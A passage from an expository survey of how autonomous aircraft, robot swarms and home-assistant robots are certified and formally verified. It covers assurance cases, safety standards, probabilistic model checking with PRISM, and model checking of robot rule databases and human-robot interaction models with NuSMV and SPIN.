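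Costello and Xu reduced the task to eight yes/no checks. The site must be large enough, level enough, low enough and free of dangerous obstructions. The wind must be within limits, the engines must have spare power, and there must be safe routes in and out. The software may choose any site that passes all eight checks, but it must abandon the approach if the site stops passing. Certifiers then need to establish only what the software will not do, without having to predict which site it will choose.

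The specification was written in the theorem prover PVS and applied to 11 hypothetical sites. One passed, and each of the other ten failed because of a single fault. Four naval commanders with authority to qualify pilots agreed that the checks would be sufficient if the assumptions behind them were valid.

Most of the problem lies in the assumptions, though. Each check in PVS is either true or false, so the analysis confirms that the software would reject any site that fails a check, which is already clear from the definition. Deciding whether an obstruction is dangerous takes a pilot's skill, but in the model that answer is an input. The model also cannot test whether the numerical limits make sense. Costello and Xu give an empty football field in calm wind as an example of an easy site, but their wind check requires a headwind of at least 2 knots, so the field would fail on a completely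 still day.

Costello and Xu acknowledge that they did not formally verify the specification and that the Navy had no approved path for certifying such a system. They present the work as a first step, to be followed by simulation and flight tests.

In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu analysed flights of a UH-1 helicopter that chose its own landing sites with a safety pilot on board. On six scripted flights, the helicopter made 33 landings and met all the contract's requirements. When testers drove a golf cart into the landing zone, it broke off its approach.

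It then flew 15 times around a Marine exercise in the Californian desert and made 46 landings. On one flight, Marines had marked the landing spot with sandbags. The software classified the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot, so the pilot took over. The software also rejected sites because of small shrubs that a pilot would have ignored, and on a flight carrying water to Marines the pilot had to land by hand.

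Senior officers who qualify pilots unanimously judged that the system could not yet make a pilot's decisions, but Costello and colleagues found that none of its choices would have been unsafe. A proof that the system never lands on an obstacle might well have succeeded, but it would not have shown that delivering water to the Marines would still require a pilot.

The comparison has limits. The developers built the system as a demonstration and gave it large safety margins. The same test pilot flew on every flight, and the field assessment relied heavily on that pilot's opinion of each landing site.

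### The Swift aircraft's assurance case

DO-178C prescribes a list of objectives, whereas an assurance case lets developers choose their own argument and evidence. Regulators of nuclear power, defence and railways have long used such cases, especially in the UK.

Engineers often draw the argument in goal-structuring notation (GSN). A rectangle contains a claim, called a goal, and a parallelogram contains the strategy for breaking it into smaller claims. Circles contain evidence, rounded shapes contain assumptions and context, and a diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

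Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011), in *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, built part of a case for NASA's Swift, an electric unmanned aircraft. One line of the argument, simplified, runs like this:

```
The Swift is safe at this site, in this weather, on this mission
  → Failures during descent are under control
    → Software failures during descent are under control
      → The autopilot is correct
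        → It calculates the aileron and elevator commands correctly
          → Proofs about the code
```

They wrote the upper part by hand, starting from an analysis of hazards. A tool called AUTOCERT generated the lower part. It starts from a command, such as the one for the ailerons that roll the aircraft, and works back through the calculations that produce it. At each step it generates formulas that must hold. Together, five automatic theorem provers proved all 51 formulas for the ailerons and all 13 for the elevators. Another program converted the chain of reasoning into GSN.

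The tools generated 152 of the 220 claims in the case, but the number of claims mostly reflects how finely the tools divide up a proof. Those 152 claims concern about 50 lines of code. The case addresses only 2 of the 14 hazards that Denney and colleagues considered, and 1 of 6 high-level safety requirements.

The proofs also show only that each calculation combines the right quantities, for example that the software gets the roll error by comparing the current roll with the desired roll. They assume that library functions work, including the one that turns a roll error into an aileron command, so they would still succeed if an engineer had tuned that function badly. The assurance case helps by making such assumptions explicit. The written version lists 20 for the ailerons alone, such as that a certain variable holds the current heading.

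Denney and colleagues also tried to calculate how much confidence to place in an argument. Their example was the claim that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle at which the wing meets the air. A proof can show that the code implements the formula, but the claim also depends on expert review of the formula, wind-tunnel calibration of a sensor and data on how often the sensor fails. They combined these in a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of a conclusion from the probabilities of the facts it depends on. With an average confidence of 0.9 in both the proof and the calibration, confidence in the claim came to about 0.73. Some inputs were the researchers' own judgements, so the result is not a measured probability.

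GSN can also be used for systems with learned components. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes. Its developers used GSN to break down the mission objective, and they verified both the neural networks that interpret its sonar images and parts of the complete control system.

### Keeping the argument up to date

An assurance case can go out of date when someone changes the software. Abeywickrama and colleagues address this with a plugin that connects the probabilistic model checker PRISM to the assurance case. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. It slows down if radiation passes one threshold and stops if it passes a higher one.

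When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the plugin runs PRISM and rebuilds the GSN argument, with one goal for each property and the new result attached as evidence. This removes the risk of copying errors and forgotten updates. It also fits joint advice from the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US that safety documents should evolve with the system.

So far this works only at the design stage, and only for PRISM. Engineers still link results from RoboChart's checker by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to add monitors that reopen a goal if one of its assumptions fails during a mission, and tools that identify which goals a software update affects.

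The plugin attaches PRISM's answer automatically, even if the formula does not mean what its description says. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower "caution" mode. The printed formula requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is at some point in caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that responded to the first warning and ignored all the others could satisfy the formula, and a robot that worked perfectly but never met any radiation would violate it.

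### Standards for road vehicles

**ISO 26262** covers harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. The ratings determine how strict the development process must be. If the vehicle has no driver, engineers can't count on anyone to take control, so the ratings tend to rise.

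**ISO 21448**, from 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, the toy robot started its motor just as a person stepped in front of it, although its sensor and program both worked as designed. Engineers look for situations that expose such weaknesses and try to show that the dangerous situations they have not found are rare enough.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, was written for autonomous products such as driverless cars. Developers must present a safety case that covers a long list of topics, but they can choose their own methods, so they could use a proof about a BDI agent directly as evidence. An assessor would still have to judge whether the whole argument was convincing.

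### The rules in late 2026

Aviation regulators have concentrated on machine learning, which fits DO-178C much worse than a written program does. Nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement. Structural coverage is also nearly meaningless for a network, because its code is mostly multiplications and additions, and a single input may run almost all of it.

EUROCAE and the US-based SAE formed a joint working group in 2019 to fill this gap. Under its document, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, developers must specify and verify training data much as they do code. The working group limited the first edition to models that finish learning before they enter service. A BDI agent with hand-written plans has no training data, so DO-178C remains the natural standard for it.

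The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work alongside one, and level 3 systems act with more independence. EASA's 2024 guidance covers machine learning only at the first two levels, so it doesn't apply to an agent that replaces the pilot. In November 2025 the agency proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

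Road regulators have gone further in letting a machine take over. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, allows a car to keep its lane without the driver's supervision on certain roads. The maximum speed was 60 kilometres per hour at first and is now 130. The regulation compares the car's performance with that of a competent and careful human driver, so regulators have had to express part of that driver's judgement in numbers, such as a reaction time. A UN forum also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with adoption planned for June 2026. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, submit to audits and tests, and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road.

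## Robot swarms and the probability of success

Aircraft regulators tolerate minor failures more readily than catastrophic ones, so they need to know how likely each failure is. Most of the checks described so far show only whether a property holds. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues gave a simple model of an aircraft a sensor that detects 95% of objects approaching head-on. With a perfect sensor, the aircraft always turns right to avoid such an object. This is false with the 95% sensor, but it would also be false with a 5% sensor, so a probability is needed to distinguish the two. If misses are independent, an aircraft with the 95% sensor has a probability of $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of turning right for all of ten oncoming objects.

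Chance matters even more in a robot swarm, a group of simple and usually identical robots that work together without a central controller. The robots often move at random and get in each other's way. Designers also expect a swarm to still succeed when some of its robots fail, so the useful measure is the whole group's probability of success.

### Markov chains and a robot looking for food

A discrete-time Markov chain is a model that moves from state to state in steps, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, define it as a set of states $S$, a starting state, labels for the facts true in each state, and a function $t(s,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. For each state $s$, the values of $t(s,s')$ over all $s'$ in $S$ add to 1. The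 probability of a path is the product of the transition probabilities along it.

For example, suppose that a searching robot has a 0.3 chance of finding food at each step. Once it has found some, it has a 0.8 chance per step of picking it up and a 0.1 chance of losing sight of it and having to search again. Otherwise it keeps trying. The chance that it finds food within three steps is one minus the chance of three failures in a row:

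$$1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$$

Picking up the food takes longer. The table shows the probability that the robot is in each state.

| After step | Searching | Trying to pick up food | Holding food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.18 | 0.432 |

Each entry is calculated from the row above it. For example, 0.52 is 0.7 × 0.7, for a robot that searches again without success, plus 0.3 × 0.1, for one that found food and lost it.

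Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds such probabilities to temporal logic. The formula $P_{\ge 0.4}[\Diamond^{\le 3}\,\text{holding}]$ means that the robot is holding food within three steps with probability at least 0.4. With $P_{=?}$ in place of $P_{\ge 0.4}$, the model checker calculates the probability. Here it is 0.432, so the formula is true, but it would be false with a threshold of 0.5.

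PRISM, the best-known checker for such formulas, has been in development since 1999, mainly at the Universities of Birmingham and Oxford. Dennis and colleagues exported agent programs to PRISM to ask questions of this kind.

### A swarm that forages

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher used PRISM to study robots that search an arena for food and bring it back to a nest. Each robot is always in one of five states.

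| State | What the robot does | When it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Looks for food | When it finds food, or after 50 seconds |
| Grabbing | Tries to pick up the food | When it succeeds or loses sight of the food, or after 50 seconds |
| Depositing | Carries food to the nest | After 50 seconds |
| Homing | Returns without food | After 50 seconds |
| Resting | Waits in the nest | After 50 seconds |

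A robot that runs out of time while searching or grabbing goes home without food. Each item of food gives the swarm 250 units of energy. A robot uses 50 units per second while searching or grabbing, 4 while homing and 2 while resting.

The states come from a 2007 model by Liu, Winfield and Sa. Konur and colleagues left out its rules for avoiding collisions. They set the chance of grabbing food at 0.8 per step and of losing sight of it at 0.1, and they varied the chance of finding it. They cite no measurements for these values. Dixon (2015), in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, reports that the PRISM model gave results similar to those of the original paper when both used the same settings.

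### Counting robots instead of tracking them

PRISM could handle models with about 10 billion states. Ten robots with five states each have $5^{10}$ joint states, and each additional robot multiplies that number by five. Konur and colleagues therefore recorded only how many robots were in each state, a method called counting abstraction. With five states, $N$ robots have $\binom{N+4}{4}$ possible sets of counts.

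| Robots | Joint states | Distinct counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 4,598,126 |

The real model needs more states than this, because it must also record how long robots have spent in each state.

Counting robots rather than tracking each one does not by itself lose accuracy if the robots are identical and independent, because it makes no difference which robot is which. For example, if two robots are searching and each has a 0.3 chance of finding food, the number that find some is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09 respectively.

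But Konur and colleagues simplified further by moving the average number of robots from one state to another at each step, rounded to the nearest whole robot. For 100 searching robots, the average is 30, and the true number would usually be within about five of that. For a single robot, however, the average is 0.3, which rounds to 0. If the rule is applied literally, a lone searcher never finds food, although its true chance of doing so within three steps is 0.657. Konur and colleagues omit the equations for lack of space, so their PRISM code may handle this case differently.

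Counting also discards the robots' identities and positions. The model therefore can't be used to check whether a particular robot never finds food. It also has to assume that the robots are well mixed, meaning that each has the same chance of finding food wherever it is, which is doubtful in an arena of fixed size where robots crowd around the nest. Konur and colleagues vary the number of robots from 100 to 500 without lowering each robot's chance of finding food, although 500 robots would interfere with one another far more. Dixon describes later versions of the model in which this chance depends on the number of foraging robots, but they still leave out position.

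### What the 0.59 measures

The table shows the main results. In the second and third rows, food becomes scarcer as the chance of finding it falls from 1 by 0.1 every 1,000 seconds.

| Property | Settings covered | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| From 2,000 to 10,000 seconds, the swarm has at least its initial energy | 100 to 500 robots, chance of finding food from 0 to 1 | 0.59 |
| Energy never falls below 1.9 million units, from a start of 2 million | 100 to 500 robots | 1 |
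| Energy rises above 3 million and also ends above it | 100 to 500 robots | 0.31 |
| After 2,000 seconds, at least 10 robots are always searching | 100 to 200 robots, λ from 0 to 1.5 | 0.99 |

The 0.59 appears to be the share of settings under which the swarm keeps its energy, though it is easy to misread as the chance that a swarm will succeed. Once the number of robots and the chance of finding food are fixed, the rounded equations contain no randomness, so each combination of settings produces only one run. This reading fits the simulations of 100 robots, in which the swarm gained energy when the chance of finding food was above 0.5 and lost energy when it was below. A swarm used where that chance is 0.2 can therefore be expected to fail, whatever the average over all settings.

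Konur and colleagues point out that PRISM can also calculate the lowest probability over a range of settings. That would be more useful to an operator who knows roughly how much food there is.

The formula behind the 0.31 requires the energy to exceed 3 million at some point and to end above 3 million, so a swarm that never gets that high counts as a failure. This differs from Konur and colleagues' description of the 0.31 as the probability that if the energy ever exceeds 3 million, it ends above 3 million.

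In the last row, robots no longer rest for a fixed time. Each resting robot leaves the nest with probability

$$\gamma_s = \frac{\lambda N_d - N_h}{N}$$

where $N_d$ is the number of robots that have just delivered food, $N_h$ is the number that have just come home without any, and λ controls how strongly success encourages searching. At λ = 0 no robot ever leaves the nest again, which is one reason the answer is below 1.

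*Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2012) is a longer version of the study. It compares the counting model with one that represents each robot separately.

### Keeping a swarm together

Counting robots by state cannot help with the Alpha algorithm, because Alpha's purpose is to control where robots are. It is designed to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. Each robot drives forward and regularly counts the robots that answer its signal. If fewer than a threshold number α answer, the robot turns around, on the assumption that it is leaving the swarm. Once enough robots answer again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm does not clump together.

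In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues checked Alpha with the ordinary model checker NuSMV. Their robots move on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so a robot that drives off the top reappears at the bottom. The property they checked was □◇connected for each robot, meaning that no robot stays disconnected forever. With four or more robots, this could hold even if the swarm had split into two groups, but they checked only swarms of two or three.

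Each robot can be in any of the 25 squares of a 5 × 5 grid, facing any of four directions, in one of two modes. That makes 200 states for one robot, 40,000 for two and 8 million for three. Checking two robots took less than a second when all robots moved at the same time. Checking three took up to an hour on a 5 × 5 grid and longer on a 6 × 6 grid.

The property held for two robots and failed for three. In one failing run, robots 1 and 2 drive north together while robot 3, beside them, drives south. The table shows how far north each robot is, with a radio range of one square and α = 1.

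| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Distance from robot 3 to robot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Robot 3 loses contact after one step and turns around, but it drives at the same speed as the others and never catches up. They don't wait for it because each still has one neighbour, which is all that α = 1 requires. Doubling the radio range or raising α to 2 did not remove the problem.

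Julien Nembrini, who developed Alpha, had described this flaw in 2005 and designed an improved algorithm, Beta, to fix it, so the NuSMV result confirmed a known problem. Dixon and colleagues also reproduced the failing runs in a simulator and proved that such runs can also occur on larger grids, so the small grid did not cause them.

The success with two robots is less secure because it depends on how the model handles timing. When the robots moved one at a time, even two of them could lose contact permanently. Dixon and colleagues had expected that version to be more realistic, since real robots share no clock. After seeing the results, they chose simultaneous movement, arguing that real robots drive at nearly the same speed and check their connections several times per step. This is reasonable, but real robots are never perfectly synchronised. The model also makes a robot move as far in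 one step as its radio reaches, whereas Alpha's designers intended steps to be much shorter.

A failing run shows that a robot can get lost, but not how often this happens. Dixon and colleagues suggest using PRISM to model the unreliability of radio near the limit of its range. Tracking the robots' positions would make such a model large, but its size can be reduced by recording positions relative to a reference instead of as fixed squares, as Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) do. On a 5 × 5 grid that wraps around, shifting the whole swarm leaves these relative positions unchanged, so up to 25 arrangements can be treated as one.

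### Results for every size of swarm

A result for three robots does not cover forty, which is a typical number in simulations of Alpha. Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for every number of robots at once. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, state the problem as

$$\forall n \ge m:\; S(n) \models \varphi$$

where $S(n)$ is the swarm with $n$ robots and $m$ is the number of robots that the property φ mentions. In general the problem is undecidable.

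Their method models $m$ robots individually and merges all the others into one abstract robot. The abstract robot records which states the others occupy, but not how many are in each. With five states, there are only 31 possible sets of occupied states, however large the swarm. When one of the merged robots leaves a state, the checker covers both the case where it was the last one there and the case where others remain.

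The abstract model over-approximates the swarm's behaviour, so if the property holds in the model, it also holds for every larger swarm. A failure is inconclusive because the model allows behaviour that is impossible in a real swarm, such as robots continuing to leave the nest forever without any returning and without the nest ever emptying.

Another approach is to find a cutoff, a number of robots such that checking a swarm of that size shows whether a property holds for all larger swarms. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that cutoffs exist under certain restrictions on how the robots communicate and what the property can express.

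Kouvaros and Lomuscio later used parameterised verification in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* to find out how many faulty robots Alpha can tolerate. A faulty robot may drive the wrong way, miscount its neighbours or fail to change mode. The property they checked is that every healthy robot knows it will be connected infinitely often. A robot "knows" this if it is true in every situation the robot cannot tell apart from its own. The property held when one robot in four was faulty and failed when one in three was.

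Different starting conditions probably explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that Alpha can fail with three healthy robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio assume that at least one robot starts out facing each of the four directions, which takes at least four robots. Their 5 × 5 grid also wraps around, so robots driving in opposite directions can meet again, whereas in an open field they would only get further apart. The result covers any number of robots, but only on this 25-square grid.

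### Adding probability

Lomuscio and Pirovano combine parameterised verification with probability. Their model leaves open which robot acts next, and the checker calculates the highest probability that any order of actions could produce. Because the problem is undecidable, their procedure may return "fail" instead of an answer.

One example shows why the size of a swarm matters. Robots drive along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a sensor that may be wrong by up to two units in either direction, with all five readings equally likely. These robots stop when the reading reaches 20 and signal the robots without sensors to stop. At position 18, each robot with a sensor has a 0.2 chance of reading 20 and stopping too early. With $n$ such robots, the chance of at least one early signal is $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 20% for one robot and 79% for seven. Adding robots with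 sensors makes this swarm less reliable, so checking only a small swarm would be misleading. The model with seven such robots already had 15.7 million states.

Lomuscio and Pirovano also checked a foraging swarm of any size, using an abstract model with 766,977 states. The table shows some of the limits they proved.

| Time allowed | Probability that the swarm delivers any food |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 steps | At most 0.25 |
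| Fewer than 8 steps | At most 0.75 |
| Fewer than 12 steps | At most 0.95 |
| Fewer than 16 steps | At most 0.99 |

These are upper limits, so they do not guarantee that the swarm will deliver anything. An operator would usually want a lower limit, which the tool can also check, but the published foraging results do not include one. A step is a single action by one robot, so a larger swarm does not get more done in 16 steps.

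*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends parameterised verification to systems with any number of agents that combine neural networks with symbolic components.

### Sampling runs and estimating probabilities

When a model is too large to search exhaustively, statistical model checking can estimate the probability that a property holds. It simulates many random runs, checks the property on each and reports the fraction that satisfy it. By a standard bound, about 18,500 independent runs are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many states the model has. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, 2016) applies both exhaustive and statistical checking to flying robots that search for a target in a way inspired by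 ants.

Sampling is much less useful for rare failures. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in a million, a tester needs about 3 million runs without a failure.

Neither method can correct a wrong probability in the model. Suppose engineers watch a robot search for 100 steps and it finds food in 30 of them. Their estimate is 0.3, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.39. The chance of finding food within three steps could then be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.77, although PRISM would calculate 0.657 from the single estimate. Engineers can instead check the whole interval and use the worst result.

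An interval does not help if the model's structure is wrong. For example, the calculation for the aircraft sensor is valid only if misses are independent. If fog causes most of them, one miss makes the next more likely, and the chance of ten correct turns is no longer $0.95^{10}$. Robots that crowd into one part of an arena break the assumption of good mixing in the same way, because they all find food or all miss it.

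Conditions can also change after the check. Abeywickrama and colleagues, whose nuclear inspection robot also relies on probabilities calculated in PRISM, want some of their planned monitors to keep a confidence score for each claim in the assurance case. If a score fell below a threshold such as 0.95, someone would have to review the claim. In a swarm, such a monitor would also need data from many robots, including any that had lost contact with the rest.

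## Robots that work with people: a home assistant and mixed teams

Researchers can model a swarm because every robot in it runs a known program, but they have no such program for the person a home robot helps. The University of Hertfordshire studies home robots in its robot house, an ordinary three-bedroom house near Hatfield with more than 50 sensors on its doors, seats and appliances. One of these robots is the Care-O-bot, a commercial robot from the German institute Fraunhofer IPA, with an arm, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice.

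### Rules with priorities

The Care-O-bot's decision layer is a database of rules, 31 of them in the standard set. Each has conditions and a list of actions. This one, slightly simplified, tells the resident about an open fridge:

```
IF    the fridge door has been open for over 30 seconds
      AND the robot has not yet alerted the resident
THEN  turn the lights yellow
      go to the living room
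      turn the lights white
      say "The fridge door is open!"
      offer two choices on the screen: go to the kitchen, or wait
      record that the resident knows
```

The robot carries out one rule at a time. If several apply, it picks the one with the highest priority, on a scale from 0 to 90. Some rules are interruptible, meaning the robot abandons them when a higher-priority rule applies. The fridge alert has priority 60, and the robot always finishes it. The rule that sends the robot to the kitchen on request has priority 40 and is interruptible.

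Dixon, Webster and colleagues (2014), in *The fridge door is open*, translated the rules by hand for the model checker NuSMV. One variable in their model records which rule the robot has chosen, and another records how many of that rule's steps it has completed. NuSMV takes the first case whose condition is true, so they listed the rules from highest priority to lowest. They left out delays of a minute or less and counted a one-hour wait in quarter-hours.

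The model lets the doorbell, fridge door, television and other sensors change at any moment, in any combination, instead of representing a person. This gave 130,593 reachable states, and NuSMV took 6 to 12 seconds to check each of seven properties.

| Property | Holds? |
|---|---|
| 1. If the fridge is open and the resident does not know, the robot eventually goes to the living room and then says so | No |
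| 2. The same, provided the robot has chosen the fridge rule | Yes |
| 3. If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | No |
| 4. The same, provided the robot eventually chooses the kitchen rule | No |
| 5. If someone is on the sofa with the television on, and the robot has not had the goal of watching television for an hour, it eventually goes to the sofa and suggests watching together | No |
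| 6. If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray goes up and the robot then records this | Yes |
| 7. If the fridge alert becomes due during a trip to the kitchen, the robot breaks off the trip at the next step (unless it is moving its tray) | Yes |

All four failures come from priorities and interruptions. Property 1 fails because the robot may answer the doorbell instead of reporting the fridge. Property 4 fails because the robot can set off for the kitchen and then abandon the trip.

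Dixon and colleagues expected these results, and not every failing run shows a fault. The sensors in the model can change freely, so someone may close the fridge while the robot is at the front door, and then there is nothing to report. In another run, the doorbell keeps ringing and the robot never responds to a fridge that stays open. A more useful property would assume that higher-priority events eventually stop for long enough for the robot to respond, but the seven properties do not include one like this.

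Property 2 also depends on the model's assumption that the robot always reaches the living room when instructed to go there, so the proof does not cover a blocked doorway.

### CRutoN

The Hertfordshire researchers changed the rules as they tried out new behaviours, and each change would have meant another translation by hand. Gainer's *Verification for a Robotic Assistant* describes CRutoN, a program that does the translation automatically. Gainer, Dixon and colleagues later published it in *CRutoN* (2017).

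CRutoN turns the database into a compact list of variables and rules, then turns that list into NuSMV's input. The database has no fixed syntax, so a user has to describe each new form of rule once. For the original rules, the user had to answer only one question, about a rule with no conditions.

The generated model gave the same seven answers as the hand-built one. This is good evidence that the translation works, but Gainer had studied the hand-built model closely, so both models could contain the same error about the rules. There was no formal definition of the rules to check the models against.

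The model's size depends on how the user treats time. By default, CRutoN ignores conditions such as the fridge door being "open for over 30 seconds", and its model has about an eighth as many possible combinations as the hand-built one. If the user keeps these conditions, CRutoN adds a counter for each, and the model becomes about twice as large as the hand-built one. With steps of 10 seconds, for example, the fridge condition needs a counter with four values, which advances while the door is open and resets when it closes.

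Both generated models still had more *reachable* states than the hand-built one. When the resident chooses an option on the screen, the hand-built model makes all the resulting changes at once, but the generated models make them one by one, which adds intermediate states.

### Rules written by residents and carers

*Teach Me–Show Me* (Saunders, Syrdal and colleagues, 2016) describes a way for older people, their relatives and their carers to add rules themselves. The user first chooses what the robot should do, such as go to the kitchen and ask about tea, and then chooses the condition that triggers it, such as the kettle being on.

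A new rule can stop an old one from running, or never run itself. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, built a checker for this. If $P(b)$ is the set of conditions of rule $b$ and $\pi(b)$ is its priority, then $b_1$ overrides $b_2$ when

$$P(b_1) \subseteq P(b_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \pi(b_1) > \pi(b_2)$$

Suppose an existing rule with priority 30 sends the robot to the kitchen when the fridge is open. A user adds a rule with priority 10 that sends it to the sofa when the fridge is open *and* someone is sitting there. Whenever the second rule applies, the first also applies and has higher priority, so the second never runs. If the priorities are equal, the two rules interfere, and the robot runs whichever the database returns first.

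Koay and colleagues' checker compares rules in pairs, takes less than a second and shows the user any two that conflict. They chose this over running a model checker on every new rule because they did not know how to explain a counterexample to someone without technical training.

The checker compares rules in pairs, so it can miss problems. If one high-priority rule applies whenever the television is on and another whenever it is off, a low-priority rule for three o'clock will never run. The checker would not report this, because neither high-priority rule overrides the low-priority one by itself. It also cannot detect that "between 10 and 11" falls within "morning".

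Koay and colleagues tried the system on 20 people aged 26 to 69, eight of whom had programmed robots before. The participants played technicians setting up the robot for a fictional older woman called Ethel. Some of their instructions conflicted. For instance, when the kettle was on, the robot had to go to the kitchen with its tray raised, but also to the sofa. Each participant did one part of the task with the checker and the other part without it.

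With the checker, 19 of the 20 participants said the system definitely or probably helped them understand how rules interfere, compared with 14 without it. For help in resolving inconsistencies, the numbers were 15 and 9. These are opinions, not counts of the conflicts participants fixed. Koay and colleagues found no significant effect of technical background, but 20 people are too few to rule one out.

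### People as Brahms agents

The NuSMV model covers the robot's choices but not what it and the resident do together. To model that interaction, researchers used Brahms, a language that NASA has used to simulate astronauts working with robots. As Dixon's *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants* explains, Brahms represents people, robots and software as agents with beliefs. Their "workframes" resemble BDI plans, with a condition, a priority and a list of activities. Activities take time, so a scheduler moves the clock forward to the next significant moment, usually the end of the shortest current activity.

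Brahms was proprietary and had no formal definition, so Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues had to write one before anyone could build a checker. *Verifying Brahms Human-Robot Teamwork Models* (Stocker, Dennis and colleagues, 2012) then presented a translator from Brahms to Promela, the input language of SPIN.

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, used the translator on the robot house. Their scenario runs from noon to 9 p.m., and the resident needs medicine at 5 p.m. It reaches SPIN in three steps:

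1. The researchers rewrite the robot's rules as workframes, usually one for each rule.
2. They write workframes for the resident, who each hour may watch television, go to the living room or the kitchen, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. Brahms makes these choices with set probabilities, but SPIN has no probabilities and tries every choice.
3. The translator turns each agent into a Promela process and each belief into a row of yes/no values, one for each agent. The row can record what the robot believes that the resident believes, which AJPF's property language cannot express.
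For the medicine, SPIN checked the property

□(B_clock time = 5pm → ◇B_robot medicine_due)

Here B_clock and B_robot mean "the clock believes" and "the robot believes". A separate agent keeps the time and announces it to the others, so SPIN checked that in every run the robot eventually learns that the medicine is due. It verified this in 9.7 seconds, after visiting 302,160 states.

The requirement was that the robot should remind the resident, but the formula covers only the robot's belief and sets no deadline. Because the model includes a clock, one could write a deadline as □(B_clock time = 6pm → B_person reminded), which means that the resident has had the reminder by six. *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (Stocker, 2013) gives a more ambitious example of this kind, that three robots and two astronauts can build a shelter within an hour.

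SPIN also verified that if the robot believes the resident has sent it to the kitchen, it eventually believes it is there. NuSMV had refuted almost the same property (number 3 in the table above). Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of the properties that an earlier Brahms model had satisfied. In the Brahms model, the doorbell never rang, only one rule could apply at a time, and the robot ignored priorities and interruptions. Both models describe the same robot, so the results differ because of what each model leaves out.

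The medicine reminder has priority 50 in the robot's database and is interruptible. The fridge alert and the doorbell rules have higher priority, so a visitor at five o'clock could delay the reminder.

### From six activities to 133

Webster and colleagues then made the resident more realistic, using sensor records of a person who had lived in the house for about four and a half days. Software inferred 569 starts and ends of activities from these records. For example, it classed someone in bed as asleep once the lamp had been off for five seconds.

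The researchers used these records in three ways. They replayed the first 21 hours exactly, because the full log was too large for SPIN. They let the resident choose freely among 26 activities. Finally, they allowed activities to overlap, such as sitting in the dining area, eating a meal and taking medicine, which produced 133 combinations. The table shows the computing resources needed to check the medicine property.

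| Model of the resident | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six choices | 302,160 | 9.7 s |
| Replay of 21 hours | 51,009 | 3.6 s |
| 26 activities | 1,122,836 | 104 s |
| 133 combinations of activities | 4,430,294 | 848 s |

All four properties they checked held for every version of the resident. Four models together do give more assurance than one, as Webster and colleagues argue, but these models share some assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent checks would be. All of them assume that every sensor is accurate and that every agent believes whatever is true. The larger models also contain only what one volunteer did in a few days, plus a few activities from the first model.

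### Why the person is hard to model

Stocker concedes that no model is guaranteed to represent a human in any given situation, because people can be unpredictable and irrational. The thesis therefore verifies what happens if people act rationally. The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

1. Whether a team succeeds depends partly on what the person does, so a proof of success needs a model of the person.
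2. People misread screens, get tired and ignore instructions. If the model leaves such behaviour out, the proof does not cover it.
3. If the model allows the person to do anything, some permitted action will defeat almost any shared goal.
4. A proof therefore covers either a shared goal with an idealised person, or very little with a real one.

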